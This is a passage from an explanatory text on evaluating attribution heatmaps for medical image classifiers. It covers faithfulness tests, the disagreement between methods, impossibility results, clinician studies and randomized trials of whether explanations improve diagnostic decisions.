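In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the deletion test's ranking of attribution methods also changed with the choice of fill-in, such as random noise, a single value or a local average. They tested more than 15 methods with a photograph classifier and over 2,000 images.

They prove that this happens even with linear models. With the earlier score S = 2x₁ + 0.1x₂ and a film where x₁ = 0.01 and x₂ = 1, setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 0.02, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.1. Gradient times input correctly ranks the second pixel higher. If the software instead adds noise that averages 0.5, the score shifts by an average of 1 for the first pixel and 0.05 for the second, and the plain gradient correctly ranks the first pixel higher. Which method gives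 the right order therefore depends on how the software changes the pixels, even though the model is the same and anyone can see how it works.

The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score came from images far from the training data, so a method can score well by quickly making the image look normal again. They also found that many fill-ins were not neutral, since the network confidently assigned a class to images consisting only of the fill-in. No existing fill-in both removed the information and kept the image close to the training data. They propose generating a fill-in for each network, which improves this trade-off.

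*EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that methods that did well on deletion did badly on insertion, and vice versa. Both tests are still common. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, and repeats the evaluation with two kinds of alteration because the scores depend on such settings. An engineer who reports a single deletion score should therefore at least name the fill-in. A result that holds for several fill-ins deserves more weight.

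### Comparing methods with each other

Another check is to run several explanation methods on the same film. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method per prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared less about the exact scores than about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

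Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If two heatmaps each highlight five patches of lung and share three, their agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or sign.

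On a photograph classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, so knowing how one method ranked the pixels would hardly help predict the other's ranking. Some of the difference between the two pairs may arise because LIME and KernelSHAP scored large patches, while the gradient methods scored single pixels.

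Agreement between two explanation maps is weak evidence that either is faithful to the classifier. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, work in much the same way, so they can make the same error. Two maps can also disagree without either being wrong, because one may show how sensitive the output is to each feature and the other how much each feature contributed to it.

The physician would still have to decide which map to use, and specialists have no good procedure for this. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the classifier so that explanation methods agree about it. The physician would then not have to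 choose, but methods that agree can still all omit something the output depends on.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can learn from an attribution about a specific question, such as whether the output would change if a marker on the film were slightly brighter. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

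- **Completeness.** As with integrated gradients, the attributions add up to the output for the film minus the output for the baseline, or minus the average output for several baselines.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution is the one it would get from its own function alone.
- **A rich class of models.** The model could be any of a large class of functions, including ones made of a few straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks can represent these.
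- **A distant baseline.** At least some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.

Suppose the user has a rule for deciding from the attribution whether the network responds to the marker. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of answering yes when the network does respond, and its specificity is its chance of answering no when the network doesn't, each taken for the worst case in the class. The theorem says that

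specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Completeness then leaves only one possible attribution, f(x) − f(b), where b is the baseline. Let x be the brightness of the marker, which is 0.5 on this film, and let the baseline be 0. Three networks could give these scores, with straight lines between the points:

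| | Score at 0 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Slope at 0.5 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network C | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −5 | 1 |

Brightening the marker a little raises network A's score, leaves network B's unchanged and lowers network C's, but integrated gradients assigns the marker an attribution of 1 in all three cases. Attributions can also differ when behaviour near the film is the same. If network B's score at 0 were 1 instead of 0, the marker's attribution would drop to 0. Linearity extends the example to whole images. If the score depends only on the marker's brightness, the marker must receive the same attribution as in the one-feature case.

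Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they describe the model near the film without comparing the film with a distant baseline. The gradient distinguishes the three networks in the table, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always detect sensitivity to small enough changes. They don't discuss Grad-CAM, but it isn't complete either, because it discards negative evidence. Methods outside the theorem can still be unreliable, and the gradient can still mislead about larger changes.

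The theorem covers every function in a large class, but training produces only some of them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks on each and tested whether attributions revealed which features the output was sensitive to and whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. The local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests used small pictures and evaluated single pixels, so they don't show whether a heatmap can identify an important region of an X-ray.

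### Asking the classifier a specific question

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state their question precisely and then answer it by running the model on altered inputs. Software can test whether the output responds to a pixel by trying random values for that pixel and checking whether the output changes. The number of runs needed depends on how steeply the output can change. In their example, the output can change by at most as much as the input, and the user wants to know if a 5% change to the input can change the output by more than 1%. The test produces no false positives, and for one pixel their formula gives a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6ⁿ after n runs, which is 92% after five.

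The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For ten pixels, a sensitivity of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, and a marker on an X-ray may cover hundreds of pixels. Testing only whether the marker affects the classification takes far fewer runs. An engineer could paint over the marker with the surrounding background on a few hundred films and count how often the classification changes. As in the deletion test, the painted films might differ from the images the network was trained on, but the engineer can check whether this matters by painting over an equally large area elsewhere. The physician would get an answer about the marker in plain words, without having to interpret any colours. However, somebody has to suspect the marker first, and heatmaps may still help suggest what to test.

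### The cost of a guaranteed explanation

A more ambitious explanation would identify a set of pixels that settles the classification whatever the rest of the film looks like. Computer scientists call such a set a sufficient reason. If S is the set, x the film and z any other film, the requirement is

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every z

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, collect and extend results on how hard such explanations are to compute. Their results for explaining a single classification include these:

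| Model | Check whether a set is sufficient | Decide whether a sufficient set of a given size exists | Check whether one feature is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Decision tree | Easy | NP-complete | Easy |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Easy |

"Easy" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For the other entries, computer scientists believe that no algorithm is fast in every case, and Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are probably the hardest of these. A single film can refute a claim that a set is sufficient, but confirming the claim may require ruling out every possible film as a counterexample. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, leaving 30 pixels free would allow more than a billion films.

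These are worst-case results, mostly for yes-or-no features, and a particular trained network might be easier to analyse. They do show that heatmaps are fast because they establish less. A gradient doesn't guarantee that the coloured region is enough to determine the classification. The last column of the table also supports the advice to ask narrow questions. A yes-or-no feature is necessary if changing it alone changes the classification, which can be checked with one extra run of the network.

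Bassan and colleagues also describe a less ambitious procedure, which starts with all the features and removes each one in turn if the remaining set is still sufficient. Nothing in the final set is superfluous, but a smaller sufficient set may exist, and removing the features in another order can give a different result. The number of sufficient sets with no superfluous features can grow exponentially with the number of features. Two engineers could therefore give the physician different regions of the same film, each with a mathematical guarantee that it is sufficient.

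Similar limits apply to explanations of the network's internal workings. A circuit is a small part of a network that reproduces its behaviour on some task. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable in the worst case, even if an approximate answer is enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives algorithms with a weaker guarantee. They find a faithful circuit from which nothing more can be removed, but a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the network.

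### Stability under further training

Vendors often update a classifier, and a physician may expect its heatmaps to stay roughly the same if its answers do. Elangovan and Ting tested whether heatmaps stay the same, using three networks that classified chest X-rays as pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19, lung opacity or normal. They computed heatmaps at an early stage of training and again after adjusting more of each network's layers. To exclude changes caused by corrected mistakes, they kept only the 2,430 films that all three networks classified correctly both times.

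Their main measure is the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in at least one. It is 1 if the highlighted regions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. They used two variants of Grad-CAM, which weight the network's feature maps differently.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
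| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations under one explanation method, and DenseNet201 under the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the model and method together, so a claim that a network has stable explanations is meaningless unless it names the method. They want researchers to report at least two methods, and manufacturers to specify the method when they apply for regulatory approval.

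The experiment supports the narrow claim that the method can affect the ranking. Only the top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 is last both times, so the result is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting describe. They also tested only two closely related methods.

They consider the objection that different methods measure different things and should be expected to disagree. They partly accept it, but reply that this is why no single method can establish stability in general. To the objection that unstable explanations don't matter as long as the classifications remain accurate, they reply that physicians will lose trust in a system that points to a different part of the lung after each update.

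That answer concerns trust, but a stable map may not be faithful. Further training changes the weights, so the network may now depend on other parts of the film. If so, a faithful map should change too. An edge detector would draw the same map before and after every update, so it would score a perfect 1 for all three networks.

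## Asking experts to judge the explanation

A heatmap can pass all of an engineer's checks and still be of no use to a physician. Researchers therefore ask clinicians what they think of explanations, or compare heatmaps with areas that clinicians mark themselves. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of explanations in medical decision aids and found that samples were small, typically fewer than 25 clinicians. The explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and their confidence in their diagnoses, but they often took extra mental effort and fitted poorly with how clinicians reason.

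### What clinicians say they want

In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues asked clinicians from two acute-care specialties which kinds of explanation would help them trust a model. Later studies showed clinicians explanations of actual models. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (2024), Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues surveyed 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists, about Grad-CAM and LIME explanations for two networks, one that detects pneumonia on children's chest X-rays and one that detects COVID-19 on CT scans.

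Nineteen of the 26 participants in Ihongbe and colleagues' study considered it crucial for practitioners to understand the reasons behind an AI system's decisions. Only four had heard of explanation tools for medical images, and 16 had never used an AI imaging tool. Asked what would make them accept AI diagnosis, participants mentioned supervision by radiologists, high accuracy, the size and source of the database, and transparency about how the system makes decisions. A hospital could meet several of these requests without heatmaps by providing a page about the training data and test results.

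*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, describes two studies in which participants wanted to understand the model's output but had no interest in the model itself. One resident physician said, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works." The physician with the 0.84 might also want to know what 0.84 means for a patient without a fever, which a heatmap can't show her.

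Clinicians also like explanations that confirm what they already think. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals strongly supported SHAP charts, and many said the charts agreed with their clinical experience. One had expected a certain blood marker to matter most and said of the chart, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. After a brief explanation, most found the charts intuitive, although some wanted them to show the normal range for each measurement.

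These clinicians praised the charts' plausibility, which is not evidence that the charts were faithful to the model. Their request for normal ranges is easier to act on, because it concerns how the chart presents the patient's data and doesn't require judging the model from the chart.

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons rated several ways of explaining software that recognizes anatomy, and gave heatmaps the lowest mean satisfaction score. One surgeon objected that the map showed where the software was looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another said it concentrated on the most obvious boundaries and neglected the transitional areas, which are the most dangerous in surgery. The first complaint applies to chest X-rays too. If software rescales every heatmap to its own maximum, the map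 for an output of 0.51 can look as vivid as the map for 0.99.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

The surgeons gave their ratings on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues. People read statements about an explanation and say how far they agree with each. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, adapted it for radiologists who were judging heatmaps of muscle scans. Their version has seven statements:

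- The interpretation was understandable.
- It had sufficient details.
- It was complete enough.
- I am satisfied with its quality.
- It was accurate enough.
- It is easy to use.
- It avoids highlighting irrelevant or misleading areas.

A physician can agree with the first statement and still misread the colours, because the questionnaire doesn't test her understanding. The statements about accuracy and irrelevant areas measure only plausibility, since she can't tell which areas are relevant to the network.

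Ihongbe and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They asked clinicians to rate explanations from one to five on criteria including confidence, which covers how truthfully an explanation reflects the model's decision process. The clinicians preferred Grad-CAM to LIME on coherence and trust, but they could not check either method against the network. Ihongbe and colleagues also summarize the ratings generously. They report that 20 participants evaluated Grad-CAM's usefulness positively, but they count a score of three, the middle of the scale, as positive.

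Satisfaction scores can still show which presentation clinicians prefer. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions on short written cases before and after seeing a decision aid's advice. The advice came as a result alone, a result with SHAP, or a result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. The clinicians accepted the advice most readily when it included the clinical interpretation.

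Their ratings rose in the same order. On a standard usability questionnaire with a maximum of 100, the mean score was 60 for the result alone, 69 with SHAP and 73 with the interpretation added. However, satisfaction and acceptance did not always rise together. Among clinicians from surgical departments, the mean satisfaction score went from 18 to 26 to 31, but the weight they gave the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it fully, went only from 0.48 to 0.50 to 0.58. That rise could easily be due to chance, though the subgroup was too small to rule out a larger effect.

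The study is good evidence that clinicians prefer medical language to a chart of scores, but it can't establish that the language describes the model correctly. Suppose an attribution method gives a high score to a patch in the lower lung, and an interpreter writes "dense area consistent with pneumonia". The sentence adds a medical reason that the attribution doesn't contain, since the network might have responded to the patch's outline or to a wire crossing it. A clinician would probably be more satisfied with the sentence than with the score, even if the sentence were wrong about the network.

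Ratings also don't show how much clinicians use an explanation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* recorded where physicians looked during a realistic simulation that included AI recommendations with four types of explanation. Afterwards, the physicians rated the explanations' overall usefulness at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. None of the four types showed a correlation between its usefulness rating and how often a physician had looked at it. A clear explanation may need only a glance, so this doesn't prove the ratings wrong, but it makes them a poor substitute for observing what clinicians do.

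### Feeling informed and being informed

Many studies measure understanding by asking people whether they understand. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions that researchers used. One study asked participants to rate the statement "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment for Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). Their ratings show only whether they feel they understand. Another study asked participants to name the three factors that had most influenced a cancer diagnosis, and researchers can mark those answers right or wrong.

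The two kinds of question can give different results. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists assessed their own understanding of six types of explanation output and often overestimated it. The study is probably *Translating the machine*, by Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025), whose 27 participants were 10 ophthalmic specialists, 10 ophthalmic practitioners and 7 oncologists. They generally agreed that they knew too little about working with AI and wanted more training. People can evidently admit to knowing little about AI in general and still be overconfident about a particular output.

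*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compares SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which removes one input at a time and records how the output changes. In two studies, participants found the Occlusion-1 explanations significantly easier to comprehend, but there was no evidence that they were better at recognizing the correct definition of the explanation. The odds of a correct answer were 1.14 times as high with Occlusion-1 in one study and 1.27 times as high in the other. Both estimates were compatible with no difference and with a modest benefit, so the studies don't show that the two methods are equally well understood.

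Clinicians may not even notice that two explanations are of different kinds. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants used software that checks photographs of faces for signs of genetic syndromes. It offered heatmaps and a separate explanation called region relevance. Participants who found one useful tended to find the other useful too, and in their comments they used the two names interchangeably. Their usefulness ratings for the heatmaps may therefore partly reflect their opinion of region relevance.

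Psychologists call one source of such overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand a complex system until they have to use or explain what they know. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes research that found the same illusion with explanations of AI models. Participants consistently rated their understanding lower after researchers asked them to apply it. In another study the survey describes, explanations that disclosed the model's inner workings improved people's measured understanding but did not significantly change how well they felt they understood the model.

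An explanation may not need any content to win people's trust. Malin Eiband and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 30 people and a prototype that recommended food. One group received no explanation, another a real one, and a third an empty one that had the form of a reason but conveyed no information. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference, and the participants weren't experts judging advice in their own field.

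A physician would probably notice an empty sentence about pneumonia, but she could easily mistake an edge detector's output for a real heatmap. Technical training may not prevent such mistakes. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a study in which people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted trust in numerical explanations.

Researchers can ask experts to predict what the network will do instead of relying on their feeling of understanding. For example, a researcher could ask the physician whether the pneumonia score would rise, fall or stay the same if someone covered the red area. An engineer then covers the area, runs the network and marks the answer. A wrong answer could mean that the physician misread the map or that the map misrepresented the network, so the test is most informative with maps that have already passed the engineer's checks.

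### Measuring overlap with experts' markings

Researchers can avoid questionnaires by comparing a heatmap with an expert's marking. A radiologist outlines the diseased area, and software measures how well the heatmap matches the outline. A common measure is intersection over union, which divides the area the two share by the total area they cover. Elangovan and Ting used the same measure to compare two heatmaps.

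The software first has to turn the colours into a region, usually by keeping everything above some threshold. The pointing game is less strict. It counts a hit if the hottest point on the map lies inside the outline, and the score for a set of films is the share of hits. Another measure, which doesn't need a threshold, is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the outline.

Suppose a film has eight equal patches and the radiologist marks the first four. Two made-up heatmaps score the patches as follows, and software highlights every patch with a score of at least 5.

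| | Scores inside the outline | Scores outside | Overlap | Pointing game | Share of attribution inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 9, 1, 1, 1 | 6, 6, 6, 1 | 1/7 = 0.14 | Hit | 12/31 = 0.39 |
| Map B | 7, 7, 7, 1 | 9, 1, 1, 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 | Miss | 22/34 = 0.65 |

Map A passes the pointing game because its peak falls inside the diseased area, even though most of its colour is outside it. Map B covers most of the diseased area but peaks just outside it. A researcher who reported only one measure could make either map look better.

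### Heatmaps against radiologists on chest X-rays

The most thorough comparison for chest X-rays is by Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, on ten findings such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. They left out pneumonia because they regard it as a clinical diagnosis that can't be made from an X-ray alone. The closest finding they included is consolidation, a region of lung filled with fluid or other material, which is a typical sign of pneumonia.

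Two radiologists outlined the findings to provide the reference. Three others outlined them independently, so that Saporta and colleagues could measure how closely radiologists agree. Without this benchmark, an overlap of 0.4 would be hard to interpret, because another radiologist might do no better. For each network design, the team averaged 30 trained networks. They scored the maps only on films where the network had correctly detected the finding, so the network's errors didn't lower the maps' scores.

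Grad-CAM on a 121-layer network was generally the best combination, but on average its overlap with the reference was still 26.6% lower than the benchmark radiologists'. In the pointing game it was 29.4% worse. The results varied greatly between findings:

| Finding | Grad-CAM's result |
|---|---|
| Lung lesion, such as a nodule | Overlap 76.2% below the radiologists', hit rate 65.9% below |
| Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers | Overlap of 0.163, hit rate of 0.357 |
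| Consolidation | Overlap 56.1% above the radiologists' |

Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists when a finding was small, had a complicated shape or appeared in several places on the film. This is expected, because Grad-CAM draws its maps on a coarse grid. Consolidation is often a broad, hazy area, which suits a coarse map better. Its borders are also hard to draw, so Grad-CAM's high score for consolidation may partly reflect disagreement among the radiologists. In the pointing game, which doesn't depend on borders, Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the radiologists on any finding.

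In the study, Grad-CAM's maps matched the reference better when the network was more confident, so they are probably least dependable in borderline cases, where a physician most wants help. For every finding, a single network also gave worse overlap with the reference than the average of 30 networks. A hospital that runs one network should therefore expect its maps to match radiologists' outlines less well than the published averages.

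Mammograms give similar results. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark by Cerekci and colleagues that used boxes radiologists had drawn around lesions. Grad-CAM scored 0.41 in the pointing game, and its variants Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.35 and 0.30, so the hottest point was outside the box more than half the time. Counting only the cancers that the network had correctly detected raised the scores by at most 0.01, so the network's missed cancers and false alarms don't explain the poor match. A box is also easier to hit than an outline, because it usually includes some healthy tissue around the lesion.

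### Seven radiologists and a muscle disease

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues combined an overlap comparison with a survey of experts. They built a network to detect distal myopathy, a group of muscle disorders, on magnetic resonance images. It classified about 95% of the images correctly. Its heatmaps came from an attention gate, a component that weights each part of the image during classification, so they are not strictly post-hoc explanations. However, they look like Grad-CAM maps, and the radiologists judged them in the same way.

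Seven radiologists with one to nine years' experience marked five images and then reviewed the heatmaps. They called the maps "very broad and generic" and complained of colour outside the relevant anatomy. Some expected the red areas to be more symmetrical. A few found individual maps meaningful or fairly useful, for instance when a map highlighted the healthier part of a muscle, which helped them recognize the diseased part. On the satisfaction scale, none agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas.

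The overlap scores supported the same conclusion. On average, about 30% of the maps' attribution fell inside the areas a senior radiologist had marked, compared with 48% to 97% for the seven radiologists' own markings. But a map's score depended heavily on whose marking was the reference. One map had 84% of its attribution inside one radiologist's marking and none inside another's. With only five images, one such disagreement can change the averages considerably.

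Five of the seven radiologists said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues wanted to measure trust in the explanations, but the answer options were statements about the model, such as "I distrust the model." The survey therefore doesn't show whether a radiologist rejected the maps or the classifications. A developer would need to know which, because better maps would be a sensible response to the first complaint but not necessarily the second.

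### Why agreement cannot settle the matter

An expert's marking records where the disease is, or where the expert thinks it is. A heatmap is supposed to record what the network depended on. A comparison between them can come out the same way for different reasons:

| | Map matches the marking | Map doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| **Map is faithful** | The network uses the area that the expert would use | The network uses other evidence |
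| **Map is unfaithful** | The match is a coincidence | The network may be using the right area, but the map doesn't show it |

An expert can see whether a heatmap matches their own reading of the image, but a poor match could come from either the network or the heatmap method, and Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. For example, their network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with a score of 0.969 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but the heatmaps mostly missed them. Grad-CAM, the heatmap method, may be too coarse to trace a thin tube. Or the network may have learned to recognize the kind of film that hospitals take of patients with tubes, perhaps from the patient's position in bed. That would be a shortcut and a reason not to use the network elsewhere.

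Other evidence isn't always a shortcut. Pesapane and colleagues describe research on models that predict a woman's future risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. Attributions concentrated on small areas when cancer was imminent, much as they would for an existing lesion, but spread over general characteristics of the breast when it was several years away. A radiologist can't outline a tumour that doesn't exist yet, so such a model could get a low pointing-game score even if its map is faithful and its prediction is sound.

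Good matches can arise by chance, and the likelihood depends on the finding. If an enlarged heart covers a quarter of the film, a randomly placed point hits it a quarter of the time. A method that always put its hottest point near the middle of the chest would hit it on almost every film without using the network. Researchers can estimate this effect by scoring such a fixed map alongside the real ones. Even a match that isn't a coincidence doesn't show what the network responded to within the area.

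Abbaspour Onari and colleagues raise a related objection to using expert markings as the correct answer. They argue that people and networks draw on different knowledge, so an explanation has to be judged against the network's own decision process. They therefore also ran a version of the deletion test on the muscle scans. They blurred each image starting with the highest-scoring parts, then repeated the process starting with the lowest-scoring parts, and compared how much the network's output dropped. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the order made no difference, the attention maps averaged 0.002.

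Blurring the areas that the maps highlighted changed the output, on average, hardly more than blurring the rest. This doesn't prove the maps unfaithful, because the network may still get enough information from blurred areas, but it gives a reason to doubt them that the radiologists could not have found by looking. The radiologists objected that the colours were in the wrong place on the muscle. More precisely placed colours might have satisfied them even if the network's output depended on the highlighted areas no more than before.

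## Measuring whether experts decide better

A hospital that adds heatmaps to its pneumonia network presumably wants its physicians to make fewer mistakes. Researchers can measure this by giving experts cases with known answers, showing them the classifier's advice on each, and counting how many they judge correctly. Neither satisfaction ratings nor a heatmap's overlap with a radiologist's outline measures this.

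### The same advice with and without an explanation

To learn what an explanation contributes, researchers have to keep everything else the same. Suppose a hospital recruits 100 physicians, and a computer assigns each of them at random to one of two groups. Both groups judge the same films and see the same outputs, such as the 0.84, but only one group also sees heatmaps. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill, experience and attitude to AI. If the physicians with heatmaps do better by more than chance would explain, the heatmaps are the reason:

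effect of the explanation = average score with advice and explanation − average score with advice alone

Some studies instead compare experts who have both advice and explanations with experts who have neither, so they cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice. In a study that Ud Din and colleagues summarize, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with a network's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, respectively. The prediction alone accounts for 5.2 of the 6 points gained, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. The heatmaps led the neurosurgeons to change some decisions, but 31% of those changes were incorrect.

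Reading the same cases twice creates another problem. Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, had three radiologists read the same lung scans first without heatmaps and then with Grad-CAM heatmaps. They conclude that explainable AI significantly improves the results. But a radiologist may notice a nodule on the second reading that she missed on the first, even without a heatmap, and in this design that would be counted as an effect of the heatmap.

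A heatmap can also reveal the classifier's answer, since a bright patch on the lung suggests that the network classified the scan as cancerous. Unless the radiologist had already seen that answer at the first reading, she could improve just by copying the network, which according to Nady and colleagues classifies about 99% of its test scans correctly. And with only three readers, the average can change noticeably if one of them performs unusually badly that day.

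Researchers can reduce these problems by having half the readers start with heatmaps and the other half without, and by leaving several weeks between the readings. Because each reader works under both conditions, differences in skill between readers matter less and the study needs fewer readers. Using separate groups, one with heatmaps and one without, requires more readers, but nobody sees a case twice.

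The choice of score matters when most cases are normal. If 43 of 50 films are clear, a radiologist who calls every film clear is right 86% of the time without finding any disease. Researchers therefore often use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases judged correctly:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (diseased films judged correctly / all diseased films + clear films judged correctly / all clear films)

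The radiologist who calls every film clear gets 50%, the same as someone who guesses at random.

### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomized experiments of this kind, with hypotheses registered in advance. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. A classifier gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. About half of the workers also saw a heatmap. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. They received a score on the same scale, again with or without a heatmap. No participant in either experiment knew how accurate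 the classifier was.

| | Factory, score alone | Factory, with heatmap | X-rays, score alone | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points in radiology (1.1 to 8.3). They did not measurably slow anyone down. These results are strong evidence that adding a heatmap to the same advice can help professionals at their own work.

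The gains from heatmaps are smaller when measured against the classifiers alone. The factory classifier had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and workers who saw only its score would have done better by always following it. Workers with heatmaps averaged 0.7 points more than the classifier, and 73.1% of them beat it. The X-ray classifier reached 82.2%. Radiologists who saw only its score did about 3 points worse than the classifier, while those with heatmaps did 1.6 points better. In both experiments, most of the benefit came from people rejecting correct advice less often.

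The radiologists did not find more lesions with heatmaps. Senoner and colleagues suggest that radiologists are cautious with or without heatmaps, because missing a lesion is worse than raising a false alarm. The published figures imply that the share of clear films they judged correctly rose from about 68% to 77%, or about four fewer false alarms per radiologist. That is still useful, since a false alarm can send a healthy patient for a CT scan.

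### What happened when the advice was wrong

According to the paper's abstract, heatmaps help people both follow right advice and overrule wrong advice. The factory workers did both, but radiologists with heatmaps overruled wrong advice less often than those without them.

Both results depend on few images. The classifiers' published accuracy implies that each made only five mistakes. The factory classifier missed two defects, the X-ray classifier missed two lesions, and each raised three false alarms. The radiologists' drop from 57.7% to 50.8% therefore amounts to about one more accepted mistake for every three radiologists. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for this drop, so it may be due to chance. The factory workers' improvement was significant, but it might not hold for mistakes unlike those five.

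If the difference between the experiments is real, a likely reason is that the factory experiment used anomaly heatmaps, which highlight where a product deviates from a faultless one. Boards of the same type should look alike, so a worker can check the highlighted spot on the board itself and see that a component is missing, or that the classifier has reacted to a speck of dust. She can do this without knowing anything about the classifier.

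A radiologist has no healthy image of the same patient's chest to compare against. A small pale spot may be a lesion or a place where a rib crosses a blood vessel, and highlighting the spot doesn't show which it is. Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM matched radiologists' outlines especially poorly for lung lesions, so a heatmap for this finding may well highlight the wrong area.

Senoner and colleagues also repeated the factory task with non-experts recruited online. Heatmaps raised the non-experts' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as they raised the workers'. Senoner and colleagues propose that explanations help experts by letting them compare the classifier's prediction with their own knowledge of the subject. If that were the main reason for the gain, the non-experts should have gained much less. The result supports the interpretation that heatmaps help by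 showing people where to look, which would help both groups.

The classifiers also differed in accuracy. The factory classifier was wrong about one board in 40, and the X-ray classifier about one film in ten. When advice is usually right, an explanation can improve decisions merely by making people more willing to accept it. Let a be the share of cases in which the advice is right, r the increase in how often people follow right advice, and w the increase in how often they accept wrong advice. For a yes-or-no question, plain accuracy changes by

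a · r − (1 − a) · w

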